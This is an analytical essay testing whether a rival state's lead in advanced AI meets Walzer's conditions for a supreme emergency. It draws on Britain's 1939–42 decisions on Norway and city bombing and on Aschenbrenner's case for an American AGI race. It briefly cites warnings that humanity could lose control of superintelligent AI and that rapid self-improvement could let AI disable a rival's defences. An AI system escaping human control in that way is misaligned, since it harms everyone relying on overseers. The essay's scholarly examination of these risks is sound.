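# Does a rival state's lead in advanced AI amount to a supreme emergency?

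## What a supreme emergency is and what is claimed about a rival's AI lead

In the ethics of war, a supreme emergency is a danger so close and so terrible that a political community may override moral limits that otherwise bind it. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the idea its standard form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He took the phrase from Winston Churchill, who applied it to Britain's struggle with Nazi Germany. Walzer kept the exception narrow, and the case he accepts, with some reluctance, is Britain's early bombing of German cities.

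Some writers now describe a Chinese lead in artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger of that order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to build AI with human-level general ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote the line as the essence of a view they argue against. Although Aschenbrenner was writing about strategy and Walzer about bombs and sieges, Walzer made his exception for cases where the survival of a free people is at stake, so his conditions offer a way to test the claim.

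### The rules and the exception

Walzer calls the moral rules on the conduct of war the war convention. It includes law, custom, professional codes, religious and philosophical principles, and bargains between enemies. He infers the rules from how people judge soldiers, because soldiers' behaviour is a poor guide to them. We learn what friendship requires in a similar way, from the complaints of disappointed friends. Some of the rules could change without violating a basic principle. For example, anthropologists have described battles in which warriors shot arrows without feathers, which fly badly and kill few men. Adding feathers would make those battles bloodier, but it would be that kind of change. Walzer thinks the ban on attacking civilians is more fundamental, because without some such limit nothing separates war from massacre.

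Walzer holds that the ban on attacking civilians applies even when breaking it would help the just side win. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed that soldiers avoid any harm that does not materially help them to victory, or that helps only slightly in comparison with its size. Walzer thinks this permits almost anything, because any officer who sincerely believes an attack will help can pass the test. The rule also misidentifies what makes such harm wrong. In Italy in 1943, Moroccan troops with the Free French fought on terms that included licence to rape. Rape may well do little for courage in battle, but the licence was wrong because it violated the women's rights. On Walzer's account, people lose the right not to be attacked only through some act of their own. Soldiers lose it by fighting, and civilians keep it even when their state is the aggressor, however valuable the other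 side's victory would be.

That leaves the case in which keeping the rules means losing to an enemy that must not win. Mao Zedong dismissed such restraint in 1938, when he mocked the "asinine ethics" of the Duke of Sung, a feudal ruler who lost a battle in 638 BC after refusing to attack an army while it was still crossing a river. Others prefer a sliding scale, on which a side may do more the more just its cause is. Absolutists say the rules hold even if the community perishes. Walzer rejects all three views. He argues that the rules hold in full until catastrophe is imminent, and that the community may then override them.

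It is easy to apply the sliding scale without noticing when one state is a democracy and the other is not. For example, someone applies it when they say that the United States may do things to Chinese civilians that China may not do to Americans, because American values are better. Walzer objects that the goodness of one side's cause cannot reduce the rights of people on the other side who have done nothing.

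### The two conditions

In chapter 16 of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer defines a supreme emergency by two conditions. The danger must be imminent (the imminence condition), and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind" (the seriousness condition). Walzer requires both, so a danger that is "close but not serious" or "serious but not close" does not qualify.

Walzer insists that a danger be serious as well as close, because people at war seldom agree on how serious a danger is and then judge it by closeness alone. Stanley Baldwin, three times Britain's prime minister, argued in 1932 that no treaty against bombing would survive a real war, since a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer replies that every state on the point of defeat has its back to the wall, but defeat may mean anything from the loss of a strip of territory or a leader's loss of face to the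 exile or murder of millions. He means the exception for the enslavement or massacre of a people, and for the end of a common life that its members inherited and hope to pass on. He also recommends a "wary disbelief" of wartime rhetoric, in which enemies nearly always look monstrous.

Even when a danger is both dreadful and near, Walzer permits no attack on innocent people "so long as other means of fighting and winning are available". The imminence condition therefore requires both that the danger is close in time and that the community has run out of adequate alternatives.

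Walzer holds, though uneasily, that a threat to a single nation can be a supreme emergency. Hardly anyone thinks a private person may kill bystanders to save his own life, so a nation's greater licence needs a justification. The number of lives at stake does not provide one, since large nations would then be entitled to do more than small ones, and he doubts that they are. His final answer is closer to a statement of conviction than an argument. He writes that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. On this view, a rival's AI lead could in principle qualify even if it endangered only the United States or only Taiwan.

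Walzer reworded the definition in a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", where he wrote that "our deepest values and our collective survival" must be in imminent danger. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, compares the two wordings and takes the later one as a more precise account of what "horrifying" means. He then restates it with "and/or" between values and survival. A people that remains alive and self-governing while its values lose ground abroad might be in a supreme emergency if "or" is enough, but not if both conditions are required. Much ordinary rivalry between great powers would also count under the "or" reading. The stricter "and" reading fits Walzer better, since he writes in the same essay of "moral as well as physical extinction", and Sandin himself concludes that Walzer ties a community's deepest values to its survival.

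### A rule with a breaking point

Philosophers class Walzer's position as threshold deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about better results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, threshold deontologists hold that a moral rule applies until the consequences of following it become dire enough to cross a threshold, beyond which the consequences determine what is right. On this view, torturing an innocent person to save two others is wrong, but doing so to save a thousand might be permissible.

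Walzer adds that the rule still holds in a supreme emergency. Civilians keep their right even when the community overrides it, so whoever gives the order does wrong and is guilty of it. Sandin finds this somewhat paradoxical, because a leader may be required to do something and still deserve blame for doing it.

It is hard to justify any particular threshold for a supreme emergency, such as a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman raised a version of this objection against Walzer's own examples in *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem* (2012). If a people may kill thousands of noncombatants to escape wholesale massacre, then presumably it may kill several hundred to escape a less murderous campaign, and so on, until little remains of the ban on killing noncombatants. Statman thinks the best solution is to treat the war convention as a kind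 of contract, though he is unsure that it works. The argument about AI could easily slide in the same way, from escaping massacre to escaping domination, and then to escaping dependence on a stronger power.

Sandin makes the different objection that communities come and go, often without any moral catastrophe. Walzer's doctrine would also seem to let a small community save itself by killing far more people than it contains, provided the deaths were so scattered that no other community disappeared. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer by arguing that the exception is tightly limited and consistent with the value he places on political community. That seems right as an account of Walzer, but it will not persuade a reader who doubts that communities have such value.

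In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether the doctrine is neutral, so that one's enemies could use it too. If falling behind in AI is a supreme emergency for the United States, it seems to be one for China as well. An exception meant for the rarest cases would then apply to whichever great power was second. An American could reply that an American lead doesn't threaten China with anything comparable, but a Chinese official might disagree.

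### How far an AI lead resembles the usual cases

In an earlier paper, which Sandin summarises, Statman identified three features that the usual cases of supreme emergency share. The threat is to a community rather than to a large number of unconnected people. It comes from someone who means harm, so earthquakes and asteroids do not normally count. The forbidden measures fall on members of the group that poses the threat, not on bystanders elsewhere.

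The supposed victim of an AI lead is plainly a community, either a nation or a group of free nations. It is much less clear that a hostile party is threatening it. Having better AI is not in itself an act against anyone, and a Chinese company can build a better model for the same commercial reasons as an American one. Showing malice requires separate evidence about what Beijing would do with the lead. One of the gravest dangers from AI may involve no hostile state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that humanity could lose control of AI far more intelligent than people, and that racing makes this more likely. Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine might extend to dangers without an enemy, such as a pandemic, though he doubts that it is defensible even in war, the case it was made for.

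Who bears the effects depends on the measure. An attack on a Chinese data centre would fall on the side posing the threat. Removing safety rules from one's own AI industry to go faster would put everyone at risk, including people in countries that have no part in the rivalry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing involves this trade of safety for speed.

Walzer wrote the doctrine of supreme emergency for the conduct of war, and the question here is only whether a rival's AI lead would meet its conditions. He has a separate test for when a state may strike first, which he calls sufficient threat. It depends on the enemy's intent, its preparations and the risk of waiting.

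### What would count as a lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it. These are working definitions, and the literature has no agreed threshold for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets it at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first system to reach that level will already be superhuman at many of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the term for systems at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

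The choice of definition affects the argument. By the low bar, which requires only that an AI be as good as the median person, AGI is close, and Rendall and colleagues note that a few people maintain it has already arrived. But an AI at that level would not obviously let anyone dominate the world, at least without an enormous number of copies and the machines to run them. The claim that AGI would be overwhelming depends on the high bar, or on superintelligence. Anyone who uses the low bar to show that AGI is near and the high bar to show that it is overwhelming is using two definitions in one argument.

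"Lead" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a country's best model is more capable than its rival's, or that the country has more AI at work in its factories, offices and armed forces. A country can have one kind of lead without the other. For example, one of its laboratories may own the best model in the world while its army operates much as before and its rival uses second-best models everywhere. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition". He disputed the talk of an arms race by pointing out that AI takes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. Rendall and colleagues report a similar doubt about economic growth. Sceptics point out that even the most brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change how anything works.

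### The claim in four links

The claim that a rival's AI lead would be a supreme emergency is a chain:

1. Advanced AI, meaning AGI or superintelligence, arrives soon.
2. The rival gets it first.
3. The rival's lead becomes overwhelming power.
4. The rival uses that power to destroy or subjugate other communities.

The closest published model is the reconstruction by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who find four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not gives an actor the means to dominate them; a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who that actor is; and some other actor is racing, or probably will. These resemble the chain, but they support the weaker conclusion that racing is in a nation's interest. That conclusion requires only that a hostile state with such power would be a grave threat. A supreme emergency requires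 more than a grave threat, since states live with grave threats for decades, and a rival that is racing may lose. Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence.

The argument depends mostly on the step from lead to power. Proponents reason that AGI could automate most or all labour, that large groups of AGI systems working together would speed up science, industry and decision-making, and that the resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Many add an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research, the improved AI does the same, and the gains compound. On that assumption, a small lead quickly becomes a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Aschenbrenner for the view that a lead of mere months could be decisive, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors for a comparison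 between a sole owner of superintelligence and the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. The result is usually called decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to defeat or coerce all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the feedback loop are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. They also describe the future course of AI capabilities as highly uncertain, and little can be inferred from the early stages of a loop about how far it will run.

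The claim is true only if all four links hold, so its probability is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier links hold. A person can therefore be fairly confident of each link and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Someone who gave each link 70%, for example, would give the whole claim about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A 24% chance of enslavement would still be dreadful. These figures are only illustrative, and Walzer declined to put numbers on Britain's danger.

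The four links also bear on different conditions. Whether the danger is imminent depends on the first three: when the AI comes, who has it, and how fast a lead turns into power. Whether the danger is serious enough depends mostly on the fourth, which has to be judged from evidence about a government and its aims. Benchmark scores and chip counts are almost no help with that. Even if all four links held, half of the imminence condition would remain open, because the threatened state might have other means. It might still be able to catch up, deter the leader or come to terms with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully crafted deterrence, is better than racing.

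## Britain against Nazi Germany, 1939 to 1942

Walzer worked out his two conditions largely from two British decisions. In April 1940 the navy mined the waters of neutral Norway, an operation Churchill considered small and innocent. Later that year the air force began to attack the centres of German cities. Walzer condemns the mining but accepts the early bombing, although the bombing was far graver. Britain faced the same enemy in both cases, but France had fallen by the time the bombing began.

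### Norway and the emergency declared too early

German industry depended on iron ore from northern Sweden. In summer the ore left by ship from the Swedish port of Luleå. In winter the Baltic froze, so trains took it to Narvik on the Norwegian coast, and German ships carried it south inside Norway's territorial waters, where the British navy could not lawfully intercept them. In September 1939 Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, proposed mining those waters to force the ships out to sea. His colleagues agreed that stopping the ore mattered but would not violate Norway's neutrality.

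Churchill tried again on 16 December with a memorandum that he later printed in his memoir *The Gathering Storm* (Distributed Proofreaders Canada e-book, 2019). Britain's defeat, he wrote, "would mean an age of barbaric violence" and would be fatal to every small country in Europe. He argued that Britain therefore had a right, and even a duty, to temporarily suspend some of the laws it was fighting to restore. "Small nations must not tie our hands", he told the Cabinet, and the letter of the law must not "in supreme emergency" obstruct those responsible for enforcing it. He expected only a technical breach of law, without bloodshed.

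Walzer accepts Churchill's account of how serious the consequences of a German victory would be, but objects that the danger was not yet close. The Allied armies had not fought a battle, nobody in the West had faced a German armoured attack, and the British had full confidence in their navy. Churchill's own reasons support Walzer, because they show that he was hoping for a quick victory. He recommended the mining as the best chance for many months of shortening the war, and thought that cutting off the ore might be "immediately decisive". Walzer calls the decision an example of overriding the rules "at the first minute rather than the last".

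The plan would have harmed Norwegians. Churchill said Germany was hiding behind the law of neutrality, but Walzer answers that the law existed mainly to protect the lives of neutral citizens and benefited the Germans only incidentally. The plan was also not as bloodless as Churchill claimed. He foresaw that Germany might respond by invading, and argued that Britain had "more to gain than lose" if it did. Walzer observes that the Norwegians evidently did not think the same was true for them, since they repeatedly refused to let British troops through. In 1918 Admiral Beatty, who commanded Britain's main fleet, had rejected a similar plan because his men would find it repugnant to coerce a small nation.

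On 22 December the Cabinet declined to act. In a cablegram of 12 January 1940, Australia's prime minister asked London to decide nothing until the Dominions had given their views. He wanted the arguments on both sides and the General Staff's estimate of how much help Britain could give Norway and Sweden if Germany attacked them. London and Paris approved the mining in late March, and the navy laid the mines on 8 April, the day before Germany invaded Norway.

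Walzer treats the German invasion of Norway as a response to months of British planning that German agents had watched, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Churchill records in his memoirs that Admiral Raeder, the head of the German navy, raised the idea of Norwegian bases in early October. Raeder also stressed to Hitler how much a British occupation of Norway would hurt Germany. According to Raeder, Hitler ordered preparations on 14 December, two days before Churchill's memorandum. By March Raeder no longer thought a British landing was an acute danger, but he still advised going ahead with the invasion.

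Churchill concluded that Britain had waited too long. Nothing relevant had changed between September and April, he wrote, except that Hitler was now ready. This is a serious argument for acting early, and it is familiar to anyone who fears a rival's growing strength. But it depends on knowing where the danger will come from, and Churchill did not know. Walzer writes that the British greatly overestimated what losing the ore would do to Germany, although the estimate was honest and Hitler shared it. The disaster of the following summer came from the defeat of France, which Churchill had not foreseen. If he had got his way in 1939, Britain would have risked Norwegian lives to avert a danger that came from somewhere else.

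Declaring an emergency early also makes it harder to describe a worse danger later. Churchill called the situation at the start of 1940 a supreme emergency, and Walzer remarks that only a Churchill could still find words for Britain's danger six months later.

### The decision to bomb cities

Walzer thinks the real emergency began in the summer of 1940, after the fall of France, and lasted two years. German armies were winning everywhere, and Britain's only means of striking at Germany was Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that attacked targets on land. Churchill said in September 1940 that "the bombers alone provide the means of victory."

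British leaders also defended the bombing as reprisal for the Blitz, the German air attacks on British cities that began in September 1940. Walzer thinks this is a poor argument and that revenge is a worse one. He cites a 1941 opinion poll in which about three-quarters of people in rural northern counties wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45% in central London, where people knew what bombing was like. Walzer thinks only the military argument deserves careful examination.

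The chronology in Overy's *The bombers and the bombed* (2014) further weakens the reprisal argument. At the start of the war, British rules of engagement made it illegal to bombard a populated area in the hope of hitting a legitimate target. On the night of 11 May 1940, four months before the Blitz, British aircraft attacked industrial and transport targets in the Rhineland city of Mönchengladbach and killed four people. The Cabinet approved a wider campaign on 15 May because the battle in France was going badly. In June the Air Ministry still regarded the intentional killing of civilians as unlawful, but by the end of October it was directing Bomber Command to cause heavy destruction in large towns. Walzer writes that after the German raid on Coventry in November, crews had orders simply to aim at the centre of a city.

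In the year when Britain's position was most desperate, its bombers attacked cities as such only occasionally. In December 1940 the RAF planned to send 235 aircraft to Mannheim in retaliation for the German bombing of Coventry, but bad weather reduced the force to 101. The raid killed 34 people and destroyed 476 houses. The air staff then gave priority to oil plants, and in March 1941 Churchill diverted the bombers to submarine bases and warships. Sustained attacks on "working class and industrial areas" became policy only with a directive of 9 July 1941. By then Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, so Britain had a great power fighting on its side. The emergency had not necessarily ended, since British leaders feared that Germany would defeat the Soviets and turn back west with the resources of a continent.

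### What the bombers could hit

Walzer explains the choice of cities partly by the limits of the aircraft. British bombers could operate effectively only at night, when they could rarely find anything smaller than a large town. In the summer of 1941 Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser and later Lord Cherwell, asked an economist on his staff, David Bensusan-Butt, to check the crews' claims against 650 photographs taken on 100 raids. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* quotes the main finding of the Butt Report, that of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, "only one in three got within five miles". Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, it was one in ten. About a third of the aircraft sent out did not attack at all, so about one in five of the whole force got within five miles of the target (2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 22%).

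Charles Portal, the head of the air force, objected that the weather had been poor, that the photographs covered only a tenth of sorties, and that inexperienced navigators had probably taken them too late. Overy agrees that the method had substantial flaws. But Bomber Command's own researchers reviewed the next three months and found that only 15% of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target.

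After such findings, Walzer argues, nobody could honestly say that the bombers were aiming at a factory and had destroyed the streets around it by accident, because the factory was the thing most likely to escape damage. Britain could either stop bombing Germany for the time being or plan for the destruction its bombers would actually cause.

That account makes the bombing of cities look more like a last resort than it was. Butt finished his report on 18 August, more than a month after the July directive. Overy argues that the air staff came to city bombing chiefly by studying the Blitz and copying what they took to be the German method. They calculated that fire did the most damage in crowded working-class districts, and they meant to kill workers and destroy their homes. Planners measured expected deaths in "Coventries". In November 1941 Sir Richard Peirse, then head of Bomber Command,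 told a sympathetic audience that his force had been attacking "the people themselves" for almost a year, and that the government preferred the world to think otherwise. If the air staff chose cities because they seemed the most effective targets, they did not meet Walzer's requirement that the innocent be attacked only when nothing else will do.

### The dead, and the end of the emergency

Walzer wrote that British terror bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Overy's more recent figure, which covers all Allied bombing, is 353,000 deaths in Germany, according to a Times Higher Education review of his longer history, *The Bombing War*. The review gives the number of British dead as 60,595.

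Walzer's estimate that "something like 100,000" people died when British and American aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945 is far too high. DW's *Fact check* (2025) explains that a commission of historians, after more than five years of work, reported in 2010 that the raids killed up to 25,000 people. Much larger numbers began to circulate within weeks of the attack. In March 1945 the Nazi foreign ministry told its diplomats in Switzerland to repeat a Swedish newspaper's estimate that the toll was nearer 200,000 than 100,000. Soon afterwards, the Dresden police put it at about 25,000. The lower toll doesn't answer Walzer's criticism of the bombing, which is that the Allies had virtually won the war by then.

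Most of the German victims died late in the war. Overy estimates that the Blitz killed about 43,000 people in Britain between September 1940 and June 1941, more than ten times as many as British raids killed in Germany over the same months. The German dead for that period therefore numbered fewer than about 4,300, or little more than 1% of the final total. The bombing only really escalated in 1943, according to The Spectator's *The Bombing War by Richard Overy* (2013), and some 37,000 people died in the attacks on Hamburg that July. The Irish Times' *Wreaking havoc from the skies over Europe* also notes that raids on Germany peaked in the last two years of the war.

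Walzer dates the end of the emergency to the summer of 1942, citing Churchill. That July, Churchill recalled that when Britain was fighting alone, it had proposed to win by shattering Germany from the air. Since then, he said, Russia's damage to the German army and the arrival of American men and munitions had "rendered other possibilities open". He still wanted to continue the bombing. Walzer thinks it should have stopped, because Britain no longer needed to attack civilians to avoid defeat. The emergency had ended because Britain had other ways to win, even though Germany was no less evil and victory was almost three years away.

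Supporters of the later raids argued that destroying cities would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer replies that even if this were true, it would not justify the raids, because by then only the speed or completeness of the Allied victory was at stake.

### The wager

Walzer defends the early bombing by imagining himself in power in those years. He supposes that Bomber Command can be effective only against cities, and that without such attacks the chance of ever defeating Germany would fall sharply. He would then be wagering a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi triumph. The killing would be certain, but nobody could be sure that it would prevent a Nazi triumph.

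A leader who makes this wager never finds out whether it was right because, as Walzer points out, the killing may have been unnecessary even if Germany loses. Since the outcome can't justify the decision, Walzer looks at how the leader reached it. The leader must have studied the case as closely as possible, taken the best advice available and sought out alternatives. The leader's perception of the danger must be neither "hysterical" nor "self-serving". If all of this holds, Walzer thinks the leader must make the wager and accept the guilt.

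Walzer sets a strict duty to look for alternatives. If there is "even a reasonable chance of another way", he writes, the leader must take it, even if it is neither safe nor certain to work. A government that chooses the forbidden measure because it seems somewhat more likely to succeed has not met his standard.

Walzer adds a test for hidden bias. Many people found the bombing easier to accept because the victims were German and some were Nazis, so he asks readers to suppose that the plan had required deliberately killing French civilians. Nearly everyone would find that harder to defend, yet French and German children have the same right not to be killed. A person who would make the wager only with the lives of enemy civilians probably values those lives less.

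### Bellamy's objections and the replies

In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy argues that no emergency can justify deliberate attacks on civilians. He makes four objections, two about the doctrine and two about the British case.

Bellamy first argues that the exception is inconsistent with the rest of Walzer's theory. He considers it plainly utilitarian, since it lets the best overall result outweigh the individual rights on which Walzer builds everything else. If civilians can lose a right because of what other people do, that right is conditional. Walzer's doctrine also allows almost anyone to claim the exception. Serb leaders in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would mean massacre and expulsion for their people. Bellamy does not find that argument very plausible, but he thinks the doctrine leaves room for it.

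Lund replies that Walzer was never trying to derive everything from one principle, and describes him as a pluralist who doubts that abstract philosophy can settle pressing political questions. If that is right, Walzer can respect rights in nearly every case and still allow them to be overridden when catastrophe is imminent, without contradicting himself. This answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, but it is a weaker response to the Serb example, because the threatened side still judges its own case.

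Critics have also asked why stateless groups may not kill civilians in an emergency if states may. Walzer later allowed that terrorism by such a group might be justified, but only against a threat of genocide. He added that no recent terrorist campaign had been a response to such a threat (quoted in Primoratz, *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, 2011).

Bellamy also worries that an exception weakens one of the most widely accepted rules of war. The Geneva Conventions protect people who take no part in the fighting, and the International Criminal Court can try leaders who order attacks on civilians, whatever their reasons. The philosopher Brian Orend answers that an absolute ban on attacking civilians is unrealistic and irresponsible, because no government will, or should, let its people be massacred to avoid doing wrong itself.

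Bellamy answers that charge with the doctrine of double effect, which permits harm that a person foresees but does not intend, if the harm is in proportion to the good and is not the means of achieving it. He argues that in an emergency commanders may have pilots fly higher for their own safety, send more bombs against a military target, and accept many more civilian deaths than usual. He would even allow small nuclear weapons against massed troops in some cases. He concedes that he can't prove fewer civilians would die.

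It is unclear how much Bellamy's test would have changed in 1941. A night raid aimed at an important factory might have passed, while one aimed at the surrounding housing would have failed, even though most of the bombs would have landed in much the same places. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu denies that intention marks the boundary and argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons for a course that they know will kill innocent people.

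The objections to the history are stronger. Bellamy argues that Britain never faced a simple choice between bombing cities and losing. It had help from Australia, Canada and India, and other ways to use its aircraft. Hugh Trenchard, the RAF's first head, had spent two decades preparing it to attack the enemy's industry and morale. In the early 1930s another officer, John Slessor, had proposed supporting the army by striking supply lines, transport and headquarters. American aircraft used this method very effectively before the Normandy landings of 1944. Bellamy thinks ministers in 1940 would have had a much wider choice if Slessor's views had prevailed. Overy similarly writes that the RAF's leaders had built Bomber Command for long-range attack, had almost no plans for working with the army, and wanted a chance to show what bombing could do.

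Walzer could reply that leaders have to fight with the forces they have, and that Churchill could not redesign the RAF in the autumn of 1940. That is a reasonable defence of Churchill but a weaker one of the British state, which had years to prepare other options. If a government neglects every other option and then declares that only one remains, it is partly responsible for the lack of alternatives.

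Bellamy also argues that bombing cities was bad strategy. German production in July 1944 was more than three times its February 1942 level, and bombing houses did nothing to stop an invading army. The German air force's failure to win control of the skies over Britain saved the country in 1940. Overy concludes that bombing in Europe "was never a war-winning strategy".

This matters to the wager only if British leaders could have known it, and by the summer of 1941 they had good evidence from their own cities. British officials calculated that the Blitz had cut the country's potential output by no more than 5%. Even heavily bombed towns recovered their previous level of activity within three to eight days, and morale had held. The air staff expected better results in Germany because they believed that Germans had less endurance, a belief for which Overy finds few sensible grounds. It is hard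 to call this studying the case as closely as possible. Much of the advice also came from an air force whose independence and budget depended on the bombers' success, which makes it harder to argue that Britain met Walzer's requirement that the perception of danger not be self-serving.

Primoratz judges the British campaign more harshly than Walzer does, although his own theory has a similar structure. He finds Walzer's view "vague and unacceptable as it stands", and replaces it with a narrower exception for "moral disaster", under which deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. He thinks no argument from emergency can justify the bombing of Germany, which he calls an "unmitigated atrocity". So one can accept that supreme emergencies are possible and still reject Walzer's main example. Given the dates and the quality of the evidence, Walzer's argument works better as an account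 of what might justify bombing civilians than as a defence of what Britain did.

### What a new case must show

By Walzer's standard, Britain did not yet face a supreme emergency in December 1939, although it was already at war with a power whose victory would have been a catastrophe. A forecast that a rival may gain overwhelming power in a few years describes a less immediate danger. A country's position resembles Britain's in the summer of 1940 only if an event comparable to the fall of France has already happened, is visible to outsiders, and has taken away the country's ordinary means of defence.

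Anyone making the claim also has to name a specific forbidden measure, not just "whatever it takes", and explain how it would avert the disaster. Sabotage abroad needs a different defence from looser safety rules at home. The French test applies to both. An American who would accept a certain risk to Chinese civilians should be willing to accept the same risk to Canadians if the plan required it.

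Advice deserves suspicion when the people giving it would gain if the government took it. The RAF's leaders believed in bombing, but they also needed it to work. An AI company that urges its government to race is in much the same position. It may be right, but the government would have to check the company's forecasts with people who have no stake in the race.

Those who declare an emergency should be able to say what would end it. On Walzer's account, Britain's emergency ended when powerful allies gave it another way to win, and British bombing killed nearly all of its German civilian victims after that point. The equivalent for a rival's AI lead would be catching up, deterrence or a verifiable agreement. If none of these would end the claimed emergency, it is not an emergency in Walzer's sense.

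## Calls for an American crash program to build AGI, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that superintelligence was probably a few years away and that the American government was not ready for it. His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues at length that a Chinese lead would threaten the survival of free countries. A congressional commission, President Trump and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, have since made related claims, mostly with less argument.

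### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's reasoning comes down to six premises and a conclusion. The label after each premise shows which of Walzer's conditions it bears on.

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years. (Closeness)
2. China can compete for it, and will try very hard once its leaders understand what is at stake. (Closeness)
3. A lead of one to three years, and perhaps of only a few months, would give its owner military dominance over everyone else. (Closeness, because it says how quickly a lead becomes dangerous, and seriousness, because it says how much power results)
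4. A dictatorship with that dominance could impose its will on other countries and make its own rule permanent. (Seriousness)
5. The record of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) makes it too dangerous to trust with such power. (Seriousness)
6. No treaty would hold while the race is close. (Closeness, because it rules out an alternative)

Therefore the United States and its allies must get there first, preferably with a lead of about two years.

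Unlike the later statements, Aschenbrenner's premises cover both of Walzer's conditions. He never mentions Walzer or uses the phrase "supreme emergency", although he opens the chapter with a quotation from Churchill about the weapons of the future.

Aschenbrenner relies on the Gulf War of 1991 for the third premise. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided bombs and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a two-year lead would equal about 20 years of earlier progress, close to the coalition's lead in 1991.

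By the same arithmetic, a three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years, and a gap of that size rarely decides a war. So his claim that "mere months" could be decisive depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, which would take the leader's AI far beyond human level before the rival's AI got there. The leader might then use AI hackers to shut down the rival's armed forces, or even destroy its nuclear weapons before it could fire them. He calls it plausible that a lead of months would be decisive, and he may be right, but the Gulf War isn't evidence for it.

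The Gulf War also shows that dominance doesn't always lead to conquest. The coalition stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A dominant state's actions depend on its aims, so the argument needs evidence about the CCP's aims.

Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions, but he points to its record, including the mass deaths under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crackdown in Hong Kong and the threats to take Taiwan by force. All of this concerns China itself or places that Beijing claims as Chinese. It is good evidence that the CCP would use superintelligence to tighten its control at home, and it gives people in Taiwan reason to be alarmed, but it is much weaker evidence that the CCP would try to end self-government in the United States or Europe. Aschenbrenner allows that even a China with superintelligence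 might leave other countries alone, but he thinks the history of such dictatorships makes it unwise to count on that.

He also relies on an assumption, stated only briefly, to connect American leadership to survival. He writes that "we owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence." If free countries can stay free only while the United States is the strongest power, then losing first place means losing freedom. Without that assumption, only an overwhelming Chinese lead would threaten anyone's survival.

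### What Aschenbrenner would do about it

The second premise, that China can compete, depends heavily on American carelessness about security. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Western laboratories would stay well ahead by default, because their better algorithms might soon be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power. He also thought China could make adequate AI chips in large numbers within a few years. It had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build bigger data centres too. But he thought China would catch up mainly by stealing American algorithms or trained models, which would be trivial because security at the laboratories was so poor.

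Most of his remedies are therefore ordinary. He wants the laboratories to lock down their secrets, build their data centres in the United States instead of in dictatorships that offer easy money, and work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. None of this breaks a moral rule, so none of it needs the excuse of a supreme emergency. A country that can still protect itself through better security also has not run out of means that break no moral rule.

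He wants the United States to have a long lead partly so that it can give up some of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its AI is under control. He fears that with a lead of only two months, Americans would race "no holds barred" and have no margin for safety. He means this as a prediction about a close race, and it is a reason to avoid one. But someone who accepts his other premises and thinks the race is already close could easily take it as permission to race that way.

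He does set aside an agreement with China, at least for a time. He calls the hope of a safety treaty fanciful, since either side could break it by secretly racing ahead. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he argues, it should offer its rivals a deal in which they accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. He expects them to accept because they will have no better option. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

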